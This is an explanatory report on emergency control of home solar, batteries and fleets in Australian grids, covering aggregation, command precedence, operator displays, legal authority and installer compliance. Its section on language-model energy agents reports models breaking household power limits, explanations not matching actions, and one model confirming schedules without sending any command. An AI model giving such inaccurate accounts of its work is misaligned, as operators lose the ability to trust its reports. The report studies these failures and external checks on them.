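A promise to absorb 1 kW for four hours limits the battery's stored energy to 8.15 kWh. Once the order starts, H, the number of hours remaining, counts down and the battery can fill the reserved space. For an evening shortage, the battery must instead hold a minimum amount of energy.

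Reserving space in a battery reduces the owner's trading income. In the earlier example, buying 10 kWh at noon and selling it in the evening earned A$3.10, or 31 cents for each kWh bought, so keeping 4 kWh empty all day would cost A$1.24. But demand is usually lowest before 3 pm, so the operator could release the space then. The battery would need only 48 minutes at full power to fill up, and on a sunny spring day the cost could be close to zero. This is much cheaper than having to cut off solar power at noon because all the batteries filled up in the morning.

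### Describe what a whole fleet can do

An aggregator can't expect a control room to study 40,000 separate batteries, so it has to describe the fleet as a whole. Adding up the batteries' limits can be very misleading. Suppose one battery can discharge at 5 kW but holds only 1 kWh, while another holds 5 kWh but can discharge at only 1 kW. Their limits add up to 6 kW and 6 kWh, which suggests they could supply 6 kW for an hour, but the first battery is empty after 12 minutes at full power, and the pair can deliver at most 2 kWh in the hour.

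*Exact Characterization of Aggregate Flexibility via Generalized Polymatroids* (Mukhi, Loho and Abate, 2025) starts from the schedules that each device can follow without breaking its power or energy limits. The fleet's feasible range is the set of all totals produced by adding together one such schedule per device, which is called a Minkowski sum. No known method calculates Minkowski sums quickly in every case for sets of this general kind, so most aggregators would need an approximation.

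An outer approximation includes everything the fleet can do, along with some things it can't. The promise of 6 kW for an hour comes from such an approximation. An inner approximation includes only what the fleet can deliver, but leaves some of it out. For the two batteries, it might include a steady 2 kW for an hour but omit the 12-minute burst of 6 kW that they can also deliver.

Operators should use an inner approximation when they count on a response, because overestimating the available response is worse than underestimating it. An outer approximation is better for estimating the harm that a faulty or hijacked platform could do, because it won't leave out a dangerous case.

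An exact description avoids both errors. Mukhi and colleagues show that one is practical for batteries and cars, because adding up bounds on each device's energy use gives the exact feasible range for the fleet. The bounds are the least and the most energy the device can use over each possible set of time steps. In the two-battery example, they would show that 1.2 kWh is available in the first 12 minutes but only 2 kWh in the whole hour. A day of 96 quarter-hours has about 8 × 10²⁸ such sets, too many to list, but the paper gives methods for finding the best total without listing the bounds and for dividing that total among the devices.

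"Exact" here refers to the mathematical model, which assumes that batteries lose no energy. A real battery that loses a tenth of its energy over a round trip can't follow every schedule in the range. If the fleet only consumes power, the method can include the charging loss, so it still works for a midday order to charge. Water heaters lose heat over time, so they don't fit the model exactly. The model also assumes that the aggregator knows when each car will leave.

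Devices also take time to respond. *Optimal and resilient coordination of virtual batteries in distribution feeders* (Brahma, Nazir and colleagues, 2020) treats each group of 100 to 200 devices as one large battery, as Bahwal and colleagues do, but adds a communication delay and a lag while the devices change their output. The simulated controller calculates targets about once a minute, then corrects them every few seconds or faster as conditions change. It also checks the local lines. Without such a check, a fleet could offer 200 MW that its batteries can produce but the local lines can't carry. Aggregators should therefore apply the operating envelopes before they calculate the range they report.

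### Decide whose command comes first

A home battery may receive incompatible commands from several parties at once. The device needs a fixed order of precedence, because it can't telephone anyone to ask. A workable order is:

| Rank | Source | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety functions in the device | Disconnection when voltage, frequency or battery temperature is dangerous |
| 2 | Distribution network operator | Import and export limits for the site |
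| 3 | System operator, in an emergency | Charging, discharging or curtailment within those limits |
| 4 | Owner | Departure times, blackout reserves and opting out of voluntary events |
| 5 | Aggregator | Trading within whatever range remains |

Each party narrows the range of allowed power, and the next one chooses within it. Suppose supply is short and the system operator orders a battery to discharge at 5 kW. The network allows the house to export 3 kW, and the household is using 1 kW. The battery discharges at 4 kW, the most that the house can use and export, and reports the 1 kW shortfall so that the operator can seek it elsewhere. Even if the aggregator wanted to wait for a better price, its command has no effect until the order ends.

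The most debatable choice is to rank the local network's limits above the system operator's orders. An order that overloads a transformer can blow a fuse and disconnect the street, and the system operator then loses the response as well. But transformers take time to overheat, and half an hour of overload may be better than a regional blackout. In that case, the network operator should raise the envelope for half an hour, because it has information about the transformer's condition that the battery lacks.

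The two operators rarely disagree when solar output is in surplus, because both want lower exports. They are more likely to conflict during an evening shortage or when the system operator wants every battery on a street to charge.

An owner's instructions take priority over the aggregator's because participation in a virtual power plant is voluntary, and contracts often let owners override the aggregator. The aggregator has to allow for these overrides when it makes commitments. Emergency orders take priority over the owner's instructions, but a government may still want to protect a small reserve for households that depend on medical equipment. It could do this by raising the minimum in the battery's storage limits, and the operator should then leave the reserved energy out of its total.

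If two commands have the same rank, the device should obey the stricter limit. Obeying the most recent command would be risky, since a delayed message could cancel a command that is still needed.

### Fallback limits and gradual release

A device that loses contact gets no information about what its neighbours are doing, so its fallback limit has to be safe without it. If both houses on the example line fall back to 1.5 kW, they raise the voltage by only 3.6 V. If only the near house loses contact, it takes up 1.2 V of the allowed rise, and the network operator can safely allow the far house about 7.4 kW.

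Devices should move to the fallback limit over 30 to 60 minutes, as AEMO suggests. If one server failed and 100,000 houses had to cut their exports from 5.4 kW to 1.5 kW, an immediate change would remove 390 MW, whereas a 30-minute ramp would remove 13 MW a minute. Each device should also wait before starting the ramp, perhaps for 15 minutes, so that restarting a home router doesn't trigger the reduction. The wait and the ramp can delay the full reduction by up to 75 minutes, so a fallback limit can't replace an order that works.

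One fallback limit may not suit the whole day. A 1.5 kW export limit is useful at noon, but it could restrict a battery's output during an evening shortage. The device could store a low limit for sunny hours and a higher one for the evening, if the line can carry it. A fallback import limit should apply only to flexible devices such as car chargers, so that a broken internet connection never stops someone from cooking.

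Lifting a limit needs the same care. If the export limit jumps from zero to 5 kW at two o'clock, every optimiser with energy to sell will start exporting at two. The limit should instead rise in steps over about half an hour, and each optimiser should plan for the rising limit. Random delays can spread the starts further. After a shortage, the import limit should rise gradually too, since many empty batteries will need to charge.

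Orders should also expire automatically, without needing a second message. Some of South Australia's older systems use one signal to switch off and another to switch back on, so a house that loses contact in between may stay off. This may be one reason the older systems were slower to return after the August 2024 drill. Within an hour, 85 per cent of their sites were exporting fully again, compared with 95 per cent on the newer system. Twenty-six of the older sites took more than a month. AEMO notes that drills can also expose existing faults, which may explain some of these delays.

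### Controllers that learn

Reinforcement learning controllers have had few trials in occupied homes. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran one for a month in a house in Indiana and compared it with a month of model predictive control. They found only 43 days of earlier residential field tests in the peer-reviewed literature. The learned controller reduced the heat pump's energy use by 20.9 per cent and the predictive one by 18.1 per cent, but the uncertainty was far larger than the difference between them. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller, once while it was still adapting and twice midway through the month. The learned controller's main advantage was quicker setup, which took about two days of control work, compared with five for the predictive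 one.

A second field test went more smoothly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in a detailed simulation of an occupied home, then installed it in that home without further training. It rarely let the rooms go outside the comfort limits. The researchers still describe commercial controllers of this kind as virtually non-existent. Both field tests concerned heating and comfort, so they give little evidence about how a learned controller would respond to an emergency order that was rare or absent in its training.

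Simulations can test rare conditions, but their results depend heavily on the task. In the grid-storage problem of *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a collection of simulated tests, none of the learning methods broke the battery's state-of-charge limits. But the neural network in the household simulation above broke its limits on one day in eight. An operator therefore can't assume that a controller is safe just because a similar one did well elsewhere.

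Language models are attractive for a different reason: a householder can simply tell them when the car must be ready. In *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) had five models schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger, using archived British prices and no physical devices. On ordinary days the models did very well, and GPT-4o-mini found the cheapest possible schedule in every run.

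The results were much worse when a cheap schedule conflicted with a limit. Compliance ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 50 per cent for Llama-3.3. GPT-4o-mini broke a 9 kW household power cap in every run that tested the cap. The car charger uses 7.4 kW and the washing machine 2 kW, so running them together exceeds the cap. Adding instructions to put hard limits before cost did not solve this, and it made Llama-3.3 worse at some tasks.

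The models' explanations also did not reliably match their actions. Claude and Gemini correctly described a 6.30 a.m. deadline but then started the appliance half an hour too late to meet it. When the models had to write their commands as ordinary text, Claude sometimes confirmed a schedule without sending any command. Control room operators who saw only the written confirmation would believe the appliance had been scheduled.

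Several of these models are old by late-2026 standards, but newer ones have related problems. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026) tested language models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, as drivers in a simulated city. They had to end each day with enough energy for the next day's commute, much like reserving capacity in a battery. Of 1,152 runs, 155 failed, 94 of them only because too little energy was left. For some models, every time they failed to save enough energy for the next day's commute, their reasoning had mentioned it. A one-sentence reminder reduced these failures by 40 to 68 per cent in the three models tested. A hard constraint on stored energy would have ruled out any plan that used up the reserve.

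*Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts a check between the language model and the house. The check recalculates the whole day's schedule and rejects anything that breaks a limit, arrives in the wrong format or takes too many attempts. In simulation, it rejected all 54 first schedules for a whole home. With more detailed feedback, the two largest models produced acceptable schedules in all six later runs. Dropping the smaller models may explain part of the improvement.

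The accepted schedules cost 19 and 88 per cent more than the best possible one. An ordinary optimiser found the best schedule in about 0.05 seconds, while the language models took 34 and 85 seconds on average. The check did not cover a battery's state of charge, lost communications or changes made by the occupants. Some schedules stopped meeting the limits when the researchers slightly changed the assumed properties of the house.

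Some field evidence supports using language models to control heating and cooling in offices. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviewed 15 papers on the subject, but only two tested a real office, for about seven and a half weeks in total. The two tests reported energy savings of 47.9 per cent. The review still finds it more credible to use a language model for explanations and proposals, with a simulation, an optimiser or a person checking the result.

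For home batteries, a language model is probably best used to turn a request such as "I need the car by half past six" into a deadline that the householder can confirm. An ordinary optimiser can then make the schedule in a fraction of a second, and more cheaply than the language model could. The optimiser would treat the operator's limits as hard constraints, and its schedule would go through the same independent check before any device acts on it.

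## Give the control-room operator information, time and authority

A battery that responds correctly to every command is little help if the command arrives an hour late. A control-room operator has to notice the problem and work out what the fleet can deliver. The companies between the operator and the battery then have to pass the command on.

### What a person has time to decide

A protective relay disconnects a faulty line in about a tenth of a second. Nobody can read a screen and react that quickly, so engineers make the decisions about relays and fast frequency reserves beforehand. They choose how much reserve to hold, the frequency at which batteries start to respond, and how fast a fleet may change its output. The equipment then acts within those limits without human approval.

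Curtailing solar, moving to a harsher method and releasing the fleet all take minutes, so a person can order them. The operator often has some warning too. Under its procedure for Victoria (AEMO, 2024), AEMO can announce a forecast of low demand up to a week ahead. AEMO's *Directions to SA Generators* lists six days in November and December 2025, including Christmas Day, when AEMO issued directions in South Australia because of low demand. On the three November days it directed the Torrens Island battery. In Victoria, AEMO expects a direction to a battery to start at 7 am and usually end by 1 pm. If the battery can't comply, whoever runs it must tell the control room as soon as possible.

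AEMO (2026) projects that control-room actions will be enough to manage low demand under typical conditions, but that rare, more onerous conditions will need further action. In those conditions, an operator could approve an order in advance. If a single smelter trip would endanger the system, the operator might arm a rule, expiring at 3 pm, that cuts 200 MW of solar as soon as the smelter trips. Approving the order in advance saves several minutes, but a faulty meter could trigger the cut, so this approach suits events that two independent measurements can confirm.

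### From AEMO to the battery

AEMO orders a result and leaves the method to others. In March 2021, it wanted South Australia's demand kept above 400 MW. The state's transmission company, ElectraNet, passed the order to SA Power Networks, which had to work out how much solar to cut and by which routes. If such an order then goes through a manufacturer's platform, several network operators may be sending orders to that platform at once while a virtual power plant commands the same devices.

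The longest delay that day came before the order went out, 48 minutes after demand first fell below the threshold. WattClarity's *Repair work on Heywood continues to affect South Australian region* reproduces a market notice in which AEMO estimated noon as the latest time it might need to intervene. But AEMO's procedure relied on demand forecasts, which had underestimated solar output and overestimated industrial demand. The system stayed secure, partly because the threshold included a safety margin. AEMO has since replaced the fixed 400 MW with a threshold that varies with forecast conditions.

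South Australia's older scheme adds another delay because SA Power Networks has to telephone the agents, usually manufacturers or aggregators, that control the solar systems. The Office of the Technical Regulator's *How do I register as a Relevant Agent?* requires each agent to have someone available during daylight, seven days a week, who can activate the disconnection within 15 minutes of the call. If two people call 12 agents and each call takes three minutes, they finish after 18 minutes. The last agent may take another 15, so 33 minutes could pass before its platform sends a command. A server that contacts every agent at once would remove the 18 minutes of calling, but each agent could still take 15 minutes to act.

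Software can also carry out an order incorrectly. On 8 February 2017, high demand and weak wind overloaded a line into South Australia. The AER, Australia's energy regulator, says the system was insecure from 5.25 pm and that AEMO told ElectraNet to disconnect 100 MW of customers at around 6 pm. ElectraNet passed the same figure to SA Power Networks. The New Daily's *SA load shedding three times level ordered* (2017) reported that SA Power Networks' automated software malfunctioned and disconnected three times that amount. About 90,000 customers lost supply, some for 40 minutes.

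Under American reliability standards, a person who receives a spoken order must repeat it back, and the person who gave it must confirm that the repetition is right. This catches a misheard number, but in 2017 everyone apparently had the right number, and only a quick measurement of the result would have caught the software's mistake.

### A budget for 30 minutes

AEMO's suggested timing gives the control room roughly half of the 30-minute limit and the devices the rest. The finer divisions below are illustrative and use the earlier example of a 200 MW shortfall after a smelter trips.

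| Step | Minutes | Clock at the end | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 3 | 3 | The operator sees that the smelter has stopped and checks that the reading is real |
| Decide | 7 | 10 | The operator calculates the shortfall, checks the available response and chooses a method |
| Relay | 5 | 15 | The order passes through the transmission company to the distribution network operator |
| Respond | 12 | 27 | Servers pass on the order and inverters reduce their output |
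| Confirm | 3 | 30 | Both control rooms compare meter readings with the order |

This budget leaves no time for a second attempt. Raising the voltage takes up to 15 minutes, so the network operator would have to start at minute 15 to finish on time. That is when the internet order goes out, so the operator would have to use the harsher method before learning whether it was necessary.

Preparing the order in advance solves much of this. If the control rooms have already agreed what to do when the smelter trips, the decision might take one minute instead of seven. The order sent over the internet would then go out at minute 9, and the network operator could watch the response for six minutes before deciding whether to raise the voltage as well. Agreeing on the plan may take an hour, but the operators usually have that long because low demand develops slowly, even though the fault is sudden.

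Three minutes is also a short time for confirmation. If homes report every five minutes at evenly spread times, only 60 per cent will have sent a new reading after three minutes. Substation meters give a total within seconds, but passing clouds and changes in consumption also affect that total, so the operator needs both the home readings and the substation total.

### What the operator's display should show

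Enrolled capacity is the easiest number to display, but it is one of the least useful. Suppose 100,000 homes have 5 kW solar systems, for an enrolled capacity of 500 MW. On a hazy day, each system produces 3.5 kW and each household uses 1 kW, so the fleet exports 250 MW. That is the most a zero-export order can remove. AEMO estimates that 50 to 68 per cent of homes would respond to a mass order, which in this case would raise operational demand by 125 to 170 MW. An operator who needed 200 MW and saw "500 MW" on the display would wrongly think the order was enough.

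AEMO wants distribution control rooms to estimate the available megawatts as close to real time as they can and pass the figure to AEMO's control room. The estimate should allow for communication problems and for large solar sites that have already switched off because prices are low.

The display also has to show how wrong the estimate might be. If each of the 100,000 homes had a 60 per cent chance of responding, the expected response would be 150 MW. Homes don't fail independently, so if one manufacturer's server handles 30 per cent of that response and stops working, 45 MW disappears at once. A calculation that assumed independence would understate this risk, giving a standard deviation of only about 0.4 MW. An operator should therefore see the response by platform, and how much would be left if the largest one failed.

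For this fleet, the main screen might look like this:

| On the display | Example | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Response available in 15 minutes | 150 MW, probably at least 125 MW | Whether to arrange another source |
| Response if the largest platform fails | 105 MW | How much fast reserve to keep |
| Orders in force | Zero export until 2.10 pm, with the name of the person who issued it | Whether to extend, cancel or change an order |
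| Confirmed response | 96 MW after 8 minutes, from readings less than 5 minutes old | Whether to use a harsher method |
| Silent or unresponsive homes | 40,000, grouped by manufacturer | Which company to call |

Homes that have not returned to service belong on a separate list for the next day, because they rarely affect the emergency itself. At Synergy, the Western Australian retailer, the platform automatically emails a list of devices that failed to reconnect after each test, and the company asks their manufacturers to restore them. Meter data arrives two or three days later and reveals some that the platform missed. Synergy finds that about 1 to 2 per cent of curtailed sites return late. Manufacturers usually reconnect them within 24 hours of a request, and Synergy notifies customers if their systems are still off after one or two weeks.

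### When human control exists only on paper

An operator with full formal authority can still have little real control. Few studies have looked at people controlling large fleets of home devices, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of control rooms and from laboratory experiments.

Operators can miss an important alarm when there are too many others. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in about 11 minutes. AEMO found that 15 to 30 per cent of correctly installed sites did not respond to mass orders. If each failure raised an alarm, 100,000 such homes would produce 15,000 to 30,000 alarms. The software should raise one alarm when the fleet's total response falls short of the order, and another if a whole platform stops responding.

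Missing alarms are just as dangerous. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working almost two hours before a blackout cut off about 50 million people. The joint American and Canadian investigation found that the company's operators didn't know the software had failed and took the lack of alarms to mean that little was wrong. A fleet display should therefore show how old its data is and make stale readings obvious, particularly when a storm that threatens the grid has also cut off home internet connections.

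People also rely too heavily on automated advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with a simulated flying task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and some followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. The participants were not professional operators, so the effect may differ in size in a control room. South Australia's delay in March 2021 had a related cause, a written procedure that gave the forecast more weight than the measured demand.

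A useful safeguard is to let a measurement trigger action even when the forecast looks good. Software that recommends an order should also show the operator the demand reading, the size of the shortfall and what would happen without the order. Requiring operators to approve recommendations they lack the time or information to check adds delay but little judgement.

Operators also lose skills they rarely use. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people with less practice for the difficult moments when they must take control. The emergency backstop is an extreme case. If six teams share the shifts in a control room and a real event happens once a year, each team handles one every six years on average. Two full drills a year would give each team only one drill every three years, so teams also need simulator practice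 in between.

### Human-on-the-loop control

In human-on-the-loop control, software runs the equipment while a person supervises and can intervene. Two papers from July 2026 propose ways to build this into energy systems.

Mazarei Saadabadi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Distributed Control of Grid-Interactive Buildings for Demand Response Participation*, simulated six air-conditioned buildings on a campus. A utility asks for a 250 kW reduction from 4 pm to 8 pm, and a facility manager decides how much to deliver. The manager sets the power of one lead building. The other five don't receive the command. They exchange comfort readings with their neighbours and adjust their power until their comfort matches the leader's. The comfort index is:

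comfort = (temperature − set point + tolerance) ÷ (2 × tolerance)

The discomfort value is 0.5 at the set point and 1 at the warmest acceptable temperature. In the lead building, which has a set point of 25 °C and a tolerance of 2 °C, the highest value in the main test (0.86) corresponds to about 26.4 °C. This scale allows buildings with different tolerances to share the discomfort fairly.

The campus cut its load from 1,037 kW to 787 kW, almost exactly as requested. The researchers also tested how quickly it could adjust to a new target. When the manager lowered the target reduction to 200 kW at 4.30 pm, the campus took 71 minutes to settle within 5 kW of it, more than twice as long as a 30-minute emergency limit would allow. When the manager made the change at 6 pm, after the buildings had reached a steady state, it took 16 minutes.

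The mathematical guarantees require exact measurements and continuous control, and the simulation held the outdoor temperature constant. The study shows that the buildings can follow a supervisor, but it doesn't test whether a real supervisor would choose well, because the researchers wrote the manager's decisions into the program. Hiding the command from the followers would be a disadvantage in an emergency, because buildings that don't receive the command can't acknowledge it.

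Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, give the person a different job. Their simulated inverter loses half its capacity, then another quarter 50 seconds later. The operator estimates how much capacity is left and chooses a caution setting, μ. When the controller wants an output v above a soft limit L, the inverter receives the command:

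output = (v + μL) ÷ (1 + μ)

In the study, the soft limit is about 0.6 and the physical limit is 0.7, in standardised units. If the controller computes a value of 0.9, a μ of 1.2 reduces it to 0.74, which the physical limit cuts to 0.7. A μ of 10 reduces it to 0.63 and keeps some capacity in reserve. But with a high μ, the inverter follows its voltage target less closely.

With μ raised from 1.2 to 10 at the second fault, the inverter kept the voltage within its limits when demand later jumped. A conventional fault-tolerant controller let it fall below 90 per cent of its normal value. But the simulation supplied the operator's estimates and settings at the moment of each fault, with no allowance for human delay or error. Dehghani and colleagues show mathematically that a worse estimate requires a more cautious setting, so it matters a great deal that the method was not tested with human operators.

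Their controller also weights the operator's estimate by a confidence score based on experience and past results. If the operator says half the capacity is left and the score is 0.5, the controller averages 50 per cent with the normal 100 per cent and uses 75 per cent. It would therefore partly discount a correct warning from an inexperienced operator. In an emergency system, it would be safer to respond to low confidence with more caution than to assume that the equipment is healthier than the operator reports.

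Neither design would replace a direct order to limit exports. Both depend on people making good judgements at particular moments, and a control room would need to test whether its own staff can do so under time pressure and with some of the readings wrong.

### Who has the legal power to give the order

Clause 4.8.9 of Australia's electricity rules lets AEMO require a registered participant to do "any act or thing" necessary to keep or make the system secure. The participant must use reasonable endeavours to comply. ElectraNet and SA Power Networks are registered participants, but a householder is not, and a manufacturer need not be. AEMO therefore relies on the network companies to pass the order on.

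At the last step, authority comes from several sources. SA Power Networks can disconnect a solar system under its connection agreement with the customer. An agent may act on an order from someone with a statutory power, or from someone that person has directed to give it. The state minister has separate powers in an electricity supply emergency. The owner also signs an authorisation and can withdraw it by written notice to the agent, but is then responsible for authorising another.

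These powers are more settled than the procedure for using them. AEMC (2026), Australia's rule-maker, notes that the electricity rules contain no explicit framework for minimum system load, so AEMO built its own by adapting the one for supply shortages. AEMO keeps revising this framework, and its *Managing Minimum System Load (MSL)* lists an updated procedure for spring 2026. This lets AEMO respond quickly to new conditions, but a company deciding whether to pay for faster servers is less certain what AEMO will expect in five years.

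The European Union's 2017 emergency and restoration code requires each transmission system operator to prepare a defence plan. Distribution network operators and "significant grid users" must carry out the plan's instructions without undue delay. Significant grid users include large generators and companies that provide reserves or adjust many devices to relieve the network, but may not include an aggregator that only trades energy. A separate 2016 code requires most new generators of 800 watts or more to have an input that can stop their output within five seconds, and lets the network operator require remote access to that input. That code excludes batteries, so authority over a home battery depends mainly on national law, the connection agreement or a contract.

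In the United States, federal reliability standards require generator operators and distribution companies to follow a transmission operator's instructions, unless that is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. But federal reliability law excludes local distribution equipment, and most home-device aggregators are not registered under the standards. The system operator can order a utility to reduce load, and the utility can then use whatever rights it has under state rules and its customer contracts. An aggregator that sells into a wholesale market also accepts that market's rules, usually for the capacity it has offered. The federal energy secretary can issue emergency orders too, but that process is too slow to be of much use with a 30-minute limit.

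In all three places, the operator's authority becomes less direct as an order gets closer to the home. A region should trace one order from the control room to one battery and write down who must obey it at each step, and under which law or contract. If a step has no entry, someone may lawfully refuse the order there.

### What the EU AI Act would change

The EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. A safety component performs a safety function, or could endanger people or property if it failed. The Act's recitals describe such components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function.

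Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, notice unusual behaviour and interpret its output correctly. The design must help them stay aware of the tendency to trust the system too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

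These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

An aggregator's ordinary optimiser would probably not be covered. A battery program that follows fixed rules written by people isn't an AI system under the Act. One that learns from data may be, but its purpose is usually to lower bills or earn revenue. The best argument for including it is that a fault in a very large fleet could disturb the whole grid and so endanger people. But reserves and protective equipment guard against such a fault injuring anyone, and the recitals emphasise direct protection, so this argument is difficult to win.

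Software that chooses which homes to curtail during an emergency is more likely to count as a safety component, as is a control-room tool that warns of an insecure system and recommends an order. If an aggregator sells one product for both trading and emergency response, the maker's description of its purpose matters. The Act also exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as software that only performs a narrow procedural task.

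Even if the Act covered the optimiser, the aggregator's staff would normally control the stop button. The Act doesn't give a grid operator the right to press it or to tell a battery to charge. Stopping the optimiser might leave 40,000 batteries idle at noon, when the operator needs them to absorb 200 MW.

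## Check each installation

An emergency order can fail at a house where the installer never connected the inverter to the Wi-Fi, even if it passes correctly through every control room. Several Australian states now require a test before the installer finishes the job. Results up to mid-2025 show that many new systems weren't ready to receive an order. These probably include most of the Queensland systems that should have been ready.

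### From the laboratory to the house

A manufacturer starts by getting its product certified. Under the national service that the Australian National University (ANU) launched in October 2025, the manufacturer tests the product itself with an online tool, then repeats the tests while ANU staff watch (Jones, 2025, *CSIP-AUS Compliance*). Certification typically takes four to six weeks, according to the Clean Energy Council, which publishes the list of approved products.

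Certification shows that a product can carry out certain commands. The developer chooses which groups of tests to take, and the certificate lists them. Developers usually test solar inverters as generators and car chargers as loads. A battery can act as either, so a network operator that may need to order it to charge should check that its certificate covers both. Approval also applies to a specific combination of inverter and communications software. Essential Energy, which runs the network in most of rural New South Wales, tells installers to check the combination before they quote a price.

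The company responsible for the software then obtains security certificates and connects to each network operator's server. Ausgrid, Endeavour Energy, Essential Energy and Evoenergy's *Utility interconnection handbook* (2025) includes a communication test at this point, but the test checks only whether the software can reach the server reliably. After the equipment is installed, the installer registers it, usually through the manufacturer's app, but registration does not show that the device will follow commands.

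A capability test is the first check of an individual installed device. Later audits can find wiring faults and wrong settings that a remote test misses, but inspectors can visit only a small share of homes.

California relies much more on certifying the product. Laboratories there test new inverter models, and since 2020 most new inverters have had to support IEEE 2030.5, the communication standard on which CSIP-AUS is based. But the utilities have not routinely connected each new home to a server and tested the connection. A utility can therefore know that an inverter model would obey an order without knowing whether a particular house would receive it.

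### AusNet's four tests

AusNet's *Solar Emergency Backstop support webinar* sets out four tests for new systems on the Victorian company's network. AusNet's server sends them one at a time and waits for each to succeed before it sends the next. Suppose a home's panels produce 4 kW and the household uses 1 kW, so the home exports 3 kW:

1. The server confirms that it can communicate with the device.
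2. It sets the default export limit of 1 kW, and exports should fall from 3 kW to 1 kW.
3. It tests the emergency control. If the order is for zero export, exports should fall to about zero.
4. It applies the final configuration.

The export limit stays at 1 kW until the installer submits the remaining paperwork, then rises to the amount approved for the site. The owner loses much of the export income in the meantime, and so has a good reason to make the installer finish.

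The home must be able to export 1.25 kW during the tests, presumably because a 1 kW limit has no visible effect on a house that exports only 0.8 kW. AusNet recommends testing when the sun is strongest. A test should take no more than 30 minutes in ideal conditions, but AusNet allows up to a week for all four tests in case clouds arrive or the installer finishes late in the day. The device has to stay online throughout, and an installer who connects it through a mobile phone can't easily leave the phone there for a week. AusNet says that devices without internet are still the biggest cause of connectivity failures.

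AusNet also warns that installers may need to override a battery manually. It doesn't give the reason, but a battery can hide what the panels are doing. In the example house, an optimiser would normally store the 3 kW surplus, leaving no exports to limit, so the test could not continue. If the battery began charging when a zero-export order arrived, exports would fall to zero even if the inverter had not responded. A battery outside the software's control could also discharge during the order and make a working inverter appear to fail.

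Holding the battery idle avoids these errors, but then the test doesn't show how the battery responds. The *Installer CSIP-AUS Commissioning Test Procedure* (2024) from Jemena, another Victorian network company, covers only solar inverters. Homes with batteries should probably have a second test with the optimiser running, in which the server compares separate readings from the panels, the battery and the grid connection.

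### How many installations are ready

AEMO collected compliance figures for its 2025 backstop report, but the states don't measure the same thing:

| State | Share | Out of | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia | 83% passed the capability test | Sites that chose flexible exports | April–June 2025 |
| Victoria | 70–80% connected to a backstop server | Installed solar capacity | June 2025 |
| Western Australia | About 75–82% able to receive an order | Sites in Synergy's scheme | July 2025 |
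| Queensland | About 71% had the signalling device | Audited systems of 10 kVA or more | May 2025 |
| Queensland | 26% worked at first inspection | Systems that had the device | May 2025 |

South Australia's pass rate took more than 20 months from July 2023 to exceed 80 per cent. It includes only customers who chose flexible exports, an operating envelope that allows up to 10 kW per phase (most homes have one phase) but can fall to zero in an emergency. If 100 homes install solar in an area that offers this choice, AEMO's figures suggest that 92 or 93 register with the network operator and about 85 per cent of those choose flexible exports. If 83 per cent of the homes with flexible exports pass the test, the operator can control about 65 of the original 100.

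Victoria reached its figure nine months after the requirement began for home systems. Its network companies compared the capacity connected to their servers with the capacity in a federal register, so one 50 kW business counts as much as ten 5 kW homes. If the ten homes are connected and the business is not, compliance is 91 per cent by number of sites but 50 per cent by capacity. Some of the missing capacity may also be exempt, as about 10 per cent of Victorian customers have exemptions, for example because they have no internet.

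Western Australia's figure dates from more than three years after its scheme began. Elsewhere in the same report, AEMO gives the lower end of the range as 73 per cent.

Queensland's two figures have to be multiplied to find the share of systems that were fully working:

0.71 × 0.26 = 0.18, or roughly 18 per cent

Among audited systems, the share that worked rose to 59 per cent after inspectors notified the installers and they made repairs. If that rate held throughout the state, the result would be:

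0.71 × 0.59 = 0.42, or about 42 per cent

Both results are rough. The 26 per cent appears to combine a measured 12 per cent for systems below 30 kVA with an assumed 60 per cent for larger ones, and the 59 per cent covers only the smaller systems. Inspectors audited only about 10 per cent of new systems in early 2025 and 2 per cent before September 2024, so most faulty systems had probably not been repaired. The true figure in mid-2025 was therefore probably closer to 18 per cent than to 42 per cent.

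The statewide rate could have been somewhat higher than 18 per cent, because the network companies direct audits towards areas and installers with poor records. About 400 randomly chosen visits would estimate the rate to within five percentage points, however many systems the state has. The companies could keep using targeted visits to find and repair faults.

### What made installers comply

SA Power Networks credits much of South Australia's improvement to a "traffic light" system in its installation portal. To keep installing on the network, a solar retailer has to get a minimum share of its systems through the capability test. SA Power Networks set the share low at first and has gradually raised it. Too many failed tests would stop a retailer's sales, so it can't dismiss them as the customer's problem.

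The clearest evidence comes from homes with a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW per phase, which customers can choose instead of flexible exports. In February 2024, only 40 per cent of these homes kept to the limit. SA Power Networks added fixed limits to the traffic-light system in June 2024, and compliance rose to 86 per cent by December and 97 per cent by June 2025. It also trained and helped installers during this period, but the size and speed of the rise after the change suggest that the threat to retailers' business mattered most.

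Fixed limits matter in an emergency because the homes that have them don't receive orders. When SA Power Networks curtailed solar on 15 February 2024, homes that broke their fixed limits accounted for 1.0 MW of the remaining generation, compared with 0.1 MW from homes that obeyed them. In the 100-home example, about 14 homes have fixed limits. Raising their compliance from 40 to 97 per cent increases the number of homes that are either controllable or properly limited from about 71 to 79. The network operator can't test seven or eight of the other 21 because they never registered and it doesn't know about them.

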